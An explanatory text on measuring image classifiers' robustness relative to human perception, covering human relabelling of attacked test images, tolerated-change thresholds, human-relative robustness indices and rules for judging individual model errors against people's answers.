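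Their budgets were very large, since 0.4 of the brightness range is 102/255. Researchers often use budgets of this size for handwritten digits, which are mostly pure black and white, but the results don't show how often the problem occurs in photographs at 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues found deceptive images showing that a change of 8/255 can make a photograph look like a different class, but they only checked images that the model got wrong. If the attack changed the class of some images without changing the model's answer, those images would be among the 7,371 that nobody checked.

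The corrected score of 79.49% is slightly too high, because removing invalid images only from the model's errors can only raise its score. If 2% of the 7,371 images that the model got right were also invalid, removing those 147 images would leave 7,224 correct answers out of 9,126, or 79.2%. The difference is small in this example, but the tester can't know its actual size without checking some of those 7,371 images.

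### Screening a test set

To screen a test set, the tester needs to sample images, have people relabel them, use a rule chosen in advance to decide which are invalid, and report the scores with and without those images.

The sample should include images the model got right as well as images it got wrong. Drawing the two groups separately makes sense because images that no longer fit their labels are probably more common among the errors. With ten people per image, checking 400 images from each group would take 8,000 answers, compared with 100,000 for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

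The raters should come from outside the research team and shouldn't see the original label or the model's answer. The tester can mix in clean versions of the same photographs, but no one should see both versions of a photograph, because the clean one would give away the answer. Raters also need a "can't tell" option, and they should have as much time as the chosen human standard allows. (Altered text needs different questions, since a single word can change what a sentence means.)

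A reasonable rule is to call an image valid if at least seven out of ten people give the original label. If an image looks equally like a cat and a dog and people choose between them at random, it has about a 17% chance of passing, compared with at least 69% under Bartoldson and colleagues' rule.

The choice of rule can determine whether an error counts. Sixty of the 100 drivers read the snowy sign correctly, so it would be valid under a simple majority rule but not under a 70% rule. A tester who is unsure which rule to use can report results under both, as long as the report states which is the main one.

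An image can fail the rule in several ways, and each calls for different treatment:

- If people also fail to recognise the clean version, the photograph was probably unclear from the start, and the attack isn't to blame.
- If at least 70% of people agree on a different label, the attack has changed the class. The tester can then score the model separately against the new label, which will reveal models that are too stable.
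- If people recognise the clean version but don't agree on any label for the altered one, the attack has made the image ambiguous, and the model's answer to it shouldn't count as right or wrong.

Once people have labelled the sample, the tester can estimate a corrected score for the whole test. Suppose 100 of the 400 errors (25%) and 8 of the 400 correct answers (2%) were on invalid images. For a model with Bartoldson and colleagues' results, about 657 of the 2,629 errors and 147 of the 7,371 correct answers would then be on invalid images. Excluding these images gives a corrected score of about 7,224 out of 9,196, or 78.6%. The 25% is uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so the report should also give a range for the corrected score.

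A sample is enough to estimate the score, but the tester needs people's answers for an image before calling the model's error on it a defect.

The report should give the original score, the corrected score and the number of invalid images in each group. This matters especially when comparing two models, since each model is tested on different attacked images. If people reject 900 of one model's images and 300 of another's, the corrected scores come from different sets of images, so a small difference in scores may not mean that either model is more robust.

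## Measuring how much change people tolerate

Corrupted photographs, unlike attacked images, can be the same for every model. A tester can therefore measure once how much frost, for example, people tolerate, then require each model to tolerate at least as much.

Hu and colleagues turned this idea into a pass-or-fail test in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022). They first find the tolerated range, the range of change over which people's answers don't get measurably worse. Then they check whether the model's answers get worse within that range.

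### A scale for visual change

The settings on programs that add frost or blur to a photograph are a poor measure of what people see. The same brightness setting can make a car easier to recognise in a dark photograph but wash out a car in a bright one. The average pixel difference between the original and altered photographs doesn't match people's impressions well either.

Hu and colleagues instead use a score called Visual Information Fidelity (VIF). It relies on a statistical model that treats an alteration as a weakening of the image's patterns plus some added noise, and treats human vision as a slightly noisy receiver. With this model, a program estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the original image and how much from the altered one. VIF is the second amount divided by the first, and visual change is whatever is missing:

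Δv = 1 − VIF

As an exception, visual change is zero when the alteration is too faint for people to see, according to a separate visibility measure. It is also zero when VIF is above 1, meaning the alteration made the picture clearer.

The values are higher than one might expect. In one example, people could still recognise a car so out of focus that its visual change was 0.985, although ResNet50 misclassified it. So a visual change of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of people fail to recognise the object, or that 80% of it is hidden.

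### What the model has to preserve

The test has two requirements. Correctness preservation says that the model should be at least as accurate on altered images within the tolerated range as on the originals:

m(altered images with Δv ≤ t_c) ≥ m(original images)

Here m is the model's accuracy and t_c is the largest visual change that leaves people's accuracy intact.

Prediction preservation says that the model should keep giving the same answers, whether or not they are correct:

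s(altered images with Δv ≤ t_p) ≥ s(barely altered images)

In this formula, s is the share of images that get the same answer before and after the alteration, and t_p is the largest visual change that leaves people's answers intact. The comparison uses barely altered images (for people, the 5% with the least visual change) because comparing unaltered images with themselves would always set the target at 100%.

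A model can meet a requirement to keep its accuracy but fail a requirement to keep its individual answers. Suppose it gets 90 out of 100 photographs right, and adding frost turns four right answers into wrong ones and four wrong answers into right ones. Its accuracy is still 90%, but eight of its answers have changed.

Both requirements compare the model with itself. Human tolerance determines the range of changes tested, but not how accurate the model has to be within that range. A model that is right 60% of the time with or without frost preserves its correctness perfectly, so a tester who cares about the level of accuracy needs a separate requirement.

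### Finding the limit for people

Hu and colleagues wanted image alterations that could cause accidents, so they checked 50 candidates against a list of hazards in machine vision and kept 45. From these, they dropped any that can't vary smoothly in strength, then chose eight that represent different hazards. The eight cover frost, blur, noise, image compression, and changes in brightness, contrast and colour.

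About 2,000 people then took part through Mechanical Turk. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and participants answered "car" or "not car". Each alteration had 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs, and five people judged every image. This produced 40,000 answers to altered photographs and 40,000 to originals. No one saw the same photograph twice.

To find the limit, the researchers sort the altered photographs by visual change, divide the scale into equal intervals and smooth the results to reduce random variation. In each interval, a binomial test compares people's accuracy with their accuracy on the originals. The limit is the point where accuracy drops significantly. (The formula printed for this cut-off is oddly worded, so anyone repeating the study should go by that stated aim.)

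Suppose people get 95% of the originals right, and one interval contains 200 answers. If 180 (90%) are correct, the drop is significant, because a result that low would occur only about 0.3% of the time if accuracy were still 95%. If 186 (93%) are correct, a result that low would occur about 13% of the time, so the drop is not significant and the tolerated range continues.

With 1,000 answers, the same 93% would be clearly significant, so the tolerated range depends partly on the size of the experiment. A small study can miss a real loss of accuracy, which makes people look more tolerant than they are and widens the range of changes the model is expected to handle. The binomial test can also make people look less tolerant than they are, because it treats all answers as independent. Five answers to the same photograph tend to agree, so 200 answers about 40 photographs provide less information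 than the test assumes. A tester should report the number of photographs and answers in each interval, and ideally a margin of error for the limit.

Hu and colleagues ran the experiment on ImageNet photographs and repeated it for four of the alterations on CIFAR-10, whose images are much smaller.

| Alteration | ImageNet, accuracy | ImageNet, same answer | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-10, same answer |
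|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 | – | – |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 | – | – |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | – |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 | – | – |

For brightness, the paper's text and its table give different limits.

For frost on ImageNet, a model should therefore stay as accurate as before up to a visual change of 0.84, and keep its answers stable up to 0.91. People's answers appear to stay stable after their accuracy begins to fall, probably because stability is harder to measure in people. Nobody saw both versions of a photograph, so the answers before and after the change come from different people, who sometimes disagree even about the same image. This disagreement can hide a small effect of the frost.

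The results for contrast are harder to explain. On ImageNet, people's answers began to change at 0.28, long before their accuracy fell at 0.77. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell first. Some of this may be chance, so treating the second decimal place as meaningful would be unwise.

The table also shows that visual change isn't a perfect measure of difficulty. A perfect measure would put people's limit at about the same value for every alteration, but they tolerated blur up to 0.98 and colour jitter only up to 0.48. A tester therefore can't apply the limit for blur to colour jitter, even on the same photographs. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by building their difficulty scale from people's accuracy instead of a formula.

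### Passing or failing a model

To check a model, Hu and colleagues draw random batches of photographs, alter them by random amounts within the tolerated range, and compare the model's results with the required level. They call the shortfall the reliability distance. A positive distance means that the model did worse than required, and a negative one means that it did better. The model passes only if

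distance + 1.645 × standard deviation ≤ 0

The 1.645 makes this a one-sided test with 95% confidence. For Gaussian noise, they tested ResNet50 on 200 batches of 50 photographs.

| | Required | Measured under noise | Distance | Standard deviation | Distance + 1.645 × standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.53% | 99.08% | 0.0045 | 0.0061 | 0.0145 |
| Same answer | 99.60% | 99.49% | 0.0011 | 0.0045 | 0.0085 |

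Both totals are above zero, so ResNet50 fails both requirements. But its loss of accuracy was less than half a percentage point, and the distance lies within one standard deviation of zero. These figures don't show that noise made the model worse, but the rule requires evidence that it didn't. That is a sensible requirement for a safety test, but it means that a model can fail because there isn't enough evidence to pass it.

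To pass when the standard deviation is 0.0061, a model would have to be one percentage point more accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones. ResNet50 already got 99.53% of the clean photographs right, so even a perfect score under noise would have improved its accuracy by only 0.47 points. The standard deviation describes variation between batches, so larger batches would reduce it, and the choice of batch size can therefore decide whether a model passes.

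None of the 13 models that Hu and colleagues tested passed with 95% confidence. Several models' answers were slightly more stable than required, but not by enough to pass. Many of the distances from the target on ImageNet were only a few thousandths, so the paper's rankings of the models deserve less weight than its finding that all of them were close to the target.

The test is also stricter with models than with people when the data are uncertain. It treats people as unaffected until the data show otherwise, but requires evidence that a model is unaffected. Fewer human answers widen the range, and fewer model results make the test harder to pass. A fairer version would let the model lose a small amount of accuracy, fixed in advance, such as the average amount people lose within the range. Drug trials use a similar margin to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one.

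In another respect, the test is too easy. It checks for a drop in people's accuracy in each interval separately, but it averages the model's accuracy over the whole range. If a tenth of the test images lie near the limit and the model loses ten percentage points on those, its overall accuracy falls by only one point. A model could therefore pass while doing badly on the most heavily frosted images that people still classify well.

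### Comparing people and models over the full range

A curve of accuracy against the amount of visual change can reveal weaknesses that a single average hides. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, measured accuracy at every level of visual change, from an intact image to one with no visual information left. Their study had 7,718 participants and 14 corruptions, including four kinds of noise and six kinds of blur. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose among 16 categories, which is harder than deciding whether a picture shows a car. They gave about 70,000 answers to corrupted images and 50,000 to originals.

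The researchers divided the scale into 40 intervals, calculated the share of correct answers in each, and fitted a smooth curve that can only fall as visual change increases. The area under the curve is the average accuracy when every level of visual change counts equally. They fitted similar curves to the share of answers that stay the same.

People's accuracy fell slowly at first and then much faster after a turning point, which came earlier for some corruptions than for others. This pattern supports the idea that people tolerate a range of change, but the range has no sharp edge, because accuracy was already falling a little before the turning point.

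Two indices compare a model's curve with people's. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) measures how nearly the model matches people:

HMRI = 1 − (area where people are ahead ÷ area under people's curve)

It reaches 1 if people are never ahead. The Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) measures how far the model exceeds people:

MRSI = area where the model is ahead ÷ area under the model's curve

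It is 0 if the model is never ahead. Suppose accuracy is constant within two parts of the scale:

| Visual change | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.8 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 50% | 60% |

The area under people's curve is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.86, and the area under the model's is 0.84. People's curve is 0.05 higher over 0.8 of the scale, an area of 0.04, so the HMRI is 1 − 0.04 ÷ 0.86, or about 0.95. The model's curve is 0.10 higher over the other 0.2, an area of 0.02, so the MRSI is 0.02 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.02.

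The model does worse than people on images that people read easily and better on images that have almost disappeared. The two averages, 86% and 84%, obscure this difference and suggest that the model is slightly worse everywhere. If the standard is that the model should tolerate any change that people tolerate, doing better on ruined images doesn't make up for doing worse on readable ones. Keeping the two indices separate prevents one from offsetting the other.

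### How the models compared

Shen and colleagues tested 21 models. Under Gaussian noise, none reached an HMRI of 1 for accuracy, so people outperformed every model on at least part of the scale. The three closest models were the largest version of DINOv2, which learned from images without labels; DeiT-B, a vision transformer; and an adversarially trained ConvNeXt. All three were more accurate than people when visual change exceeded 0.85, and all three had an HMRI of 1 for keeping the same answer.

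Every model scored higher than people for stable answers at small levels of change, probably because of how the comparison was made. A model without random elements always gives the same answer to the same image, so its curve starts at 100%. People's curve starts lower because the comparison again involves different people. A fairer comparison would show some participants the same photograph twice, far enough apart that they don't remember it.

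The results for uniform noise show why a model's score on one index is a poor predictor of its score on the other. DeiT-B was closer to people than the smaller DeiT-S at visual changes below 0.8, so it had the higher HMRI. Above 0.8, its accuracy fell far below that of DeiT-S, which therefore had the higher MRSI. DeiT-B would be the better choice for a car that must process slightly noisy images, and DeiT-S for recovering something from images that people can barely read.

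The gaps between people and models were largest for blur. Shen and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are the most promising design for reaching human robustness. However, the study included only three of them, and the models also differed in size and training, so it can't separate the effect of design from the effects of those differences.

Standard test sets may miss some of these gaps. ImageNet-C's five fixed strengths cover only 33% to 59% of the scale, depending on the corruption. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no images with a visual change below 0.5, where people cope easily and a model's errors are hardest to excuse. This limited coverage can change how models rank. One ResNet-50 variant scored higher than another on ImageNet-C's noisy images but lower over the full range. The new test sets also have few images at some levels of visual change, mainly for two kinds of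 noise that become strong very quickly as the setting increases. The smooth curve fills in values at those levels.

Further training on about 12,000 images reduced the gaps for a standard ResNet-50. Its HMRI for accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.69 for frost and from 0.57 to 0.77 for glass blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass. Developers can therefore improve a model's score by training it for the corruptions in the test, but these results don't show that the model would handle corruptions it wasn't trained for any better.

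### Saving on human answers

Running a new experiment for each corruption is expensive, so Shen and colleagues looked for corruptions that affect people in the same way. They found that people's curves were similar across the four kinds of noise and across five of the kinds of blur, but motion blur was different. A tester with human data for Gaussian noise could therefore reuse it for uniform noise.

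Each kind of noise needs its own test because the models respond to them differently. Most scored higher under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise, and the difference appeared mainly at visual changes above 0.8. If people can't tell two kinds of noise apart but a model fails on one of them, the failure is useful evidence of a defect.

Testers can also quickly check whether two corruptions are similar enough to share data. Participants see corrupted images and say whether the same corruption produced them. If they do no better than chance, the tester treats the two corruptions as equivalent. The check takes about five minutes of viewing time, compared with more than five hours for a full experiment. It can miss pairs that look different but are equally hard to see through. Chance-level performance on only a few answers is also weak evidence that two corruptions are the same, so the tester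 should still collect a small set of labels for the new one.

### Newer models and unfamiliar distortions

Since then, the best models have caught up with people on some tests. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that noise, blur and compression no longer test how models handle the unexpected, because models now learn from huge collections of web images that already contain these distortions. They therefore designed six artificial distortions that are rare online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, another covers it with stickers, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines.

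The study compared 58 vision models with 19 university students, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds in a laboratory and chose among 16 categories. The best models did about as well as the best participants on mosaics, vertical lines and a distortion that imitates a digital glitch, although people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. On stickers, geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares, the best model did far better than the best person.

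These comparisons pair the highest-scoring model with the highest-scoring person in each condition, so they don't show that any one model matches people in every condition. Many of the other models did worse than people on mosaics and glitches. The study also can't show whether a current model would reach an HMRI of 1, because the distortions, viewing time and participants were different. To find out, a tester would have to run the model on Shen and colleagues' images, which are public along with the human data.

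Li and colleagues also trained one model on the distortions to see how much information was left in the images. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on stickers and from 45% to 81% on mosaics. The tolerated range therefore measures how much change people can handle, and images can still contain useful information beyond it. A model that still answers correctly beyond that range may be using real evidence, perhaps in the background of the picture.

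A tester should count a drop in the model's accuracy against the model when the change is within the range people tolerate. An error outside that range may still have been avoidable, because if other models recognise the object, a better answer was possible, even though this standard didn't require one.

### Where the limits apply

A limit applies to the kind of photographs used to measure it. Hu and colleagues compared curves from two random selections, each containing 60% of their images, with the curve from the full set and found no meaningful difference. This supports reusing the limits for other photographs from the same collection, though some agreement was inevitable because the selections shared images with each other and with the full set. The limits differed a lot between collections. People tolerated compression up to 0.94 on ImageNet but only 0.60 on CIFAR-10, whose tiny images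 look blurry even unaltered.

How much frost people tolerate also depends on the task. Deciding whether a picture shows a car is easier than naming the make, so people would probably tolerate less frost if they had to name the make. They might tolerate more if they had longer to look.

Visual change also works only for alterations that affect pixels locally, such as noise, blur or a change in contrast. It doesn't suit a rotated object or a new camera angle, where nearly every pixel can change while the object remains easy to recognise. Shen and colleagues mention newer measures that use neural networks to compare images and may cover more kinds of change, but they kept VIF because the newer measures may depend unpredictably on their training data.

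Combining several measures can help. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes work with a company that inspects photographs of power-grid equipment for faults. The company wanted to know whether a system that worked in South Korea would also work in Canada, so it added artificial snow to Korean photographs. Some of the resulting images were useless because the snow hid everything or appeared in places that made no sense.

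To filter these out, Ghobari and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 13 image-comparison measures, including VIF, with people's judgments as the correct answers. When the classifier is confident, it sorts the image itself. Otherwise a person decides, and the classifier learns from the decision. The method sorted images correctly 97% of the time on average across the power-grid photographs and the images from Hu and colleagues. Using several measures instead of VIF alone improved the results by 4.6%. Because people judged whether each altered image was an acceptable test, the method finds usable images but doesn't measure how much snow an inspector can see through.

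*RobustSpring* (2025), a benchmark for systems that estimate motion and depth from images, has a similar limitation. Its developers set the strength of each corruption with a different similarity score, then asked people which of three versions looked "reasonably" corrupted. On average, 87% of their choices matched the strength the developers had set. The survey is a useful check that the images look realistic. But people who find an image reasonable can still misjudge distances in it, so a tolerated range has to come from people doing the task.

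Measuring human tolerance is harder when the task is more complicated than choosing a label. *DecompoVision* (2023) extends the method to object detection, where a system must find and name each object, and to instance segmentation, where it must also outline each one. According to the *DecompoVision* website, the framework splits these tasks into steps, collects human data for each step, and then combines the requirements. Testers can see which step a system failed at, and they can reuse the human data for a step in any other task that includes it.

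A tolerated range describes people's average accuracy across photographs, even when the study used the right photographs and the right task. If accuracy stays steady up to a visual change of 0.84, a few frosted photographs below that limit may still be unreadable without measurably lowering the average. Others above the limit may be clear. VIF covers the whole photograph, so frost on an empty patch of sky can raise the visual change without hiding anything people need for the task.

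The snowy speed-limit sign shows the opposite case. Only 60 of the 100 drivers read it correctly, but the visual change is probably small if the sign fills a small part of the photograph and snow covers part of one digit. By the average, a model should have no trouble with so little change.

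## Judging single errors against people's answers

To judge whether the model's misreading of the snowy sign is a defect, the tester needs people's answers to the same image, because an average over many photographs can't show this. The tester needs to count how many people get the sign wrong and how many give the same wrong answer as the model.

The counts can lead to different verdicts. Forty of the 100 drivers failed to read the sign as 30, and 35 of those 40 read it as 80.

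| Model's answer | Drivers who failed | Drivers who gave the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| 50 | 40 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

A tester who counts only failures has to treat "80" and "50" alike, although no driver read the sign as 50. If the tester excuses errors only where most people fail, "80" counts as a defect because 60 drivers read the sign correctly, even though more than a third of all the drivers read it as 80.

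Once the tester has removed invalid inputs, most people get every remaining image right, so counting how many people fail on an image does little to distinguish one model error from another. The judgment of a single error therefore depends mainly on how many people gave the same answer as the model.

### Asking people to accept or reject an answer

The quickest check is to show people the model's answer and ask whether it fits. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, Stock and Cisse (2017) showed five crowd workers each photograph that a network had misclassified, together with the network's answer, and asked whether that class was relevant to the image. They counted the answer as correct if at least four of the five said yes.

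On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the workers accepted about 58% of the labels that had been counted as errors for the classifier ResNet-101, which lowered its error rate from 22.69% to 9.47%. These labels often described something else in the picture, such as the wing of an airliner.

Stock and Cisse then attacked photographs from 20 classes, and the network's accuracy fell from 77.31% to 7.96%. The workers agreed with 22.01% of its answers to the adversarial examples. But correcting for their answers lowered the error rate only from 92.04% to 76.78%, so they excused 16.6% of all the errors. The two percentages are consistent if the 22.01% covers only the errors that the attack caused. The attack added 69.35 percentage points of errors, and the workers excused 15.26 points, or 22% of the added errors.

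People were therefore much less willing to accept errors caused by an attack than ordinary ones. They still accepted more than a fifth of the attack errors, probably because the attack often pushed the network towards something already in the picture. In one example, the network's answer for a vehicle with a red cross changed from "jeep" to "ambulance". Someone who accepts "ambulance" as relevant might still have said "jeep" if asked to name the vehicle.

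Agreement also depended on what the workers saw. It rose from 22.01% to 30.80% when they saw only the eight regions of each image that best supported the network's answer. Some answers that looked wrong for the whole image seemed plausible for the fragments. A tester who wants people to judge the error should therefore show them the whole image.

### A panel that graded mistakes by severity

Crowd workers struggle with fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog. For *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) therefore had five members of their own team review the mistakes of ViT-3B, a classifier with three billion parameters. The photographs were unaltered and came from the part of ImageNet for which Shankar and colleagues had collected several acceptable labels per image. The model appeared to make 676 mistakes even when any of those labels counted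 as correct.

In 221 cases, no earlier reviewer had judged the model's answer. Each panel member assessed all of these alone, using a labelling guide, other photographs of the class and web searches. In one case, the model had called a yellow car a taxi. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found that taxis there were the same car model and had the same style of number plate, and accepted the answer.

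The panel discussed every case its members disagreed on, so that a member who had noticed something could persuade the others. It then took a majority vote and recorded ties as unclear. In 140 of the 221 cases, the model was right or the original label was wrong.

Next, the panel re-examined the remaining 536 mistakes and overturned some earlier decisions. In total, it removed 298 of the 676 mistakes (44%), either because the answer was correct or unclear or because the label was faulty. It graded the other 378 by severity.

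| Severity | Definition | Example | Share of the 378 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Obviously wrong to a person who understands the class definitions | Dough that the model called a jigsaw puzzle | 40.7% |
| Minor | Probably wrong to such a person, but in a more subtle way | A kuvasz that the model called a Great Pyrenees | 59.3% |

The major mistakes are about 40% of the confirmed mistakes but about 23% of the original 676. A second model, Greedy Soups, made fewer confirmed mistakes (249), and 35.7% of them were major.

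The panel also classified each mistake by type. ViT-3B confused similar classes in 64.0% of cases. In another 14.3%, the picture contained something without an ImageNet label and the model chose the nearest class, such as hamster for a chinchilla. In most of the rest, the model named an object that often appears in such scenes but wasn't there. In some others, it misclassified an unusual example of a class.

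These grades are the panel's predictions about people, since nobody asked a wider group to name the objects. The panel expected untrained people to see dough rather than a jigsaw puzzle. That is probably right, but it would be easy to check. The two breeds are a harder case because both are large white dogs. Many people would fail to identify the kuvasz, and some might well answer "Great Pyrenees". The error could therefore be reasonable by the average person's standard but still a defect by a dog judge's.

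### Reviewers who see the model's answer

Vasudevan and colleagues' panel saw the model's answer and its confidence score while deciding whether the answer was wrong. This is efficient, but the panelists were checking a suggested answer instead of naming the object themselves, and seeing a suggestion can sway people's judgment.

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that a label can look plausible until a better one appears beside it. The collectors of the original ImageNet labels searched the web for pictures of a class and then asked people whether that class was present. These people accepted "quill" for a feather boa and "passenger car" for a school bus.

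In their relabelling, Beyer and colleagues showed raters up to eight candidate labels at once. Five raters judged each image. They answered "yes" if they were 95% sure that a label applied, "no" if they were 95% sure that it didn't, and "maybe" otherwise. A statistical method then estimated each rater's error rate and combined the answers accordingly, which worked better than a simple majority vote.

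The candidate labels came from the original label and six models. If all six models agreed with the original label, nobody reviewed the image. About half of the 50,000 images went unreviewed for this reason, so a mistake that the models shared with the original label could survive.

In a follow-up study, raters saw answers that had counted as model errors, along with the accepted labels and example pictures. They could call each answer a clear mistake, not a mistake, or undecidable. Without the last option, raters would have to guess when they couldn't tell classes apart, and their guesses would look like real judgments.

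Even trained annotators often change their minds when they see a model's answer. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, asked annotators to recheck images where GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, disagreed with their labels. The annotators saw the competing answers without knowing where each came from. In about half of the cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own.

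GPT-4o may have found real mistakes, or its suggestions may have influenced the annotators. To separate these effects, the study would have needed a group that took a second look without suggestions. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) extended the relabelling to the whole validation set and acknowledges that even anonymous predictions "may still nudge annotators towards certain labels".

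The simplest way to keep a model's answer from influencing people is to have them name the object before they see any model's answer. If the tester also wants to know what users accept, a separate group can judge the model's answers mixed with decoys, which are plausible wrong labels that the model didn't give. If raters accept 22% of the model's wrong answers but also 15% of the decoys, most of their agreement reflects a general willingness to say yes.

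### Sorting errors by program

A panel can't review every model, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, wrote a program to sort errors and applied it to 962 models. It tries possible explanations in order of severity, starting with the mildest, and stops at the first that fits:

- overlapping classes or a missing label, in which case the answer wasn't really wrong,
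- confusion with a similar class,
- confusion with a class similar to an object that has no ImageNet label,
- an unusual example of the class,
- an object that often appears alongside the one shown.

Errors that fit none of these count as model failures. To define similar classes, the researchers built 161 groups whose members an untrained person could reasonably confuse.

Of the 378 ViT-3B mistakes that the panel had categorised, the program left 62 unexplained and gave the same category as the panel for 73.1% of the rest. It is consistent and easy to rerun, but it tends to choose the mildest explanation, and it groups classes rather than individual images. Frost might hide the difference between a wolf and a husky in one photograph but not in another, and the program would label both confusions minor. It is better suited to choosing which errors people should look at first.

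Newer work uses AI models as judges, though mainly to find wrong labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined 1,892 ImageNet photographs that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Among those with a clear human verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% in the whole validation set. An image that defeats every model may therefore simply have the wrong label. (Estimates for the whole set vary. Volkov and colleagues put the share of wrong labels at about 12%, while *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) puts it at about 20%.)

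Guo also had two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, look for wrong labels, and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On images that classifiers had gotten wrong, 86% of the labels that both models rejected were in fact wrong, and the models found 68% of the wrong labels. On random images, these figures fell to 68% and 47%. In a sample from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier failed on them, the models found only one of the 14 wrong labels that a human annotator found.

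So a tester who uses AI judges has to check them against people on the same kind of images, and frosted or attacked photographs would need a separate check. Even an AI judge that assesses labels accurately doesn't show which wrong answers people would give.

### Recording every answer people give

To find out which mistakes people share, the tester needs the full set of their answers to each image. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected such answers for all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 answers from 2,571 online participants, or about 51 per image.

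Participants chose among the ten classes without a time limit and without seeing any model's answer. The labels around the image changed position between participants, so a habit of clicking in one place couldn't favour one class. Each person judged 200 images in about 15 minutes, with an obvious image after every 20 trials as an attention check. The researchers excluded the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks.

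Peterson and colleagues argue that confusing a dog with a cat is a better mistake than confusing it with a truck. Ordinary accuracy doesn't measure this difference, but the spread of people's answers to each image can show which mistakes are better. Suppose 80% of people say "cat" for each of two photographs. For the first, the remaining 20% all say "dog". For the second, their answers are scattered over nine classes. A model that answers "dog" shares a common human mistake on the first photograph but not on the second.

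People agree about most of these images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scores how far people's answers depart from the official label, and in its experiments more than 80% of the images had low scores. As models became more accurate, their remaining errors fell increasingly on images with higher scores.

CIFAR-10H contains people's answers for unaltered photographs, so a tester can use it to find which ones were already confusing before an attack or a frost effect altered them. To learn what people see in the altered versions, the tester has to collect new answers.

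### A sorting rule for 160 errors

In an invented example, a model gets 200 of 1,000 altered images wrong. Screening shows that 40 of those errors are on invalid inputs, where half or fewer of the people asked gave the original label. That leaves 160 errors to sort.

For each error, 20 new raters name the object from the same list of classes the model used, without seeing the model's answer. The tester counts how many of the 20 chose the model's wrong answer and uses that count to estimate the share of people in general who would choose it.

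A sample of 20 leaves a lot of uncertainty, so the rule uses limits instead of the raw share. The 95% upper limit is the share at which a count this low would occur only 5% of the time. If none of n raters gives the model's answer, it is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 0 of 20, the upper limit is 13.9%. The lower limit works the other way round and is the share at which a count this high would occur only 5% of the time. With a line at 15%, an error is

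- a defect if the upper limit is below 15%,
- reasonable if the lower limit is above 15%,
- undecided otherwise.

| Raters giving the model's answer | Lower limit | Upper limit | Errors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 96 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.3% | 21.6% | 17 | Undecided |
| 2 | 1.8% | 28.3% | 10 | Undecided |
| 3 | 4.2% | 34.4% | 7 | Undecided |
| 4 | 7.1% | 40.1% | 6 | Undecided |
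| 5 | 10.4% | 45.6% | 4 | Undecided |
| 6 | 14.0% | 50.8% | 4 | Undecided |
| 7 | 17.7% | 55.8% | 5 | Reasonable |
| 8 | 21.7% | 60.6% | 4 | Reasonable |
| 9 or more | at least 25.9% | at least 65.3% | 7 | Reasonable |

The model has 96 defects, 16 reasonable errors and 48 undecided ones. The report should give all three numbers, since the true number of defects could plausibly be anywhere from about 96 to 144. Counting the undecided errors as reasonable would understate the number of defects, and counting them as defects would overstate it.

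Some verdicts will be wrong by chance. If exactly 15% of people would give the model's answer, there is still a 3.9% chance that none of 20 raters gives it. If all 160 errors were like that, the tester would wrongly call about six of them defects. In practice there should be fewer, because the chance falls quickly as the share of people who would give the model's answer rises. At 30%, the chance is less than one in 1,000.

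The rule is much worse at recognising reasonable errors. If a quarter of people share the model's mistake, there is only about a 21% chance that at least seven of 20 raters will make it, so most such errors are left undecided. A stricter screening rule makes this worse. If an input is valid only when at least 70% of people give the original label, at most 30% can share the model's answer, so few errors will reach seven out of 20. The tester should therefore choose the two rules together.

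### Moving the line and choosing the number of raters

Like any cut-off, the 15% line is the tester's own choice, so it helps to show readers how the verdicts change when it moves. For the same 160 errors and 20 raters:

| Line | Matching answers for a defect | Matching answers for a reasonable error | Defects | Undecided | Reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Impossible | 5 or more | 0 | 136 | 24 |
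| 15% | 0 | 7 or more | 96 | 48 | 16 |
| 20% | 0 | 8 or more | 96 | 53 | 11 |
| 25% | 0 or 1 | 9 or more | 113 | 40 | 7 |

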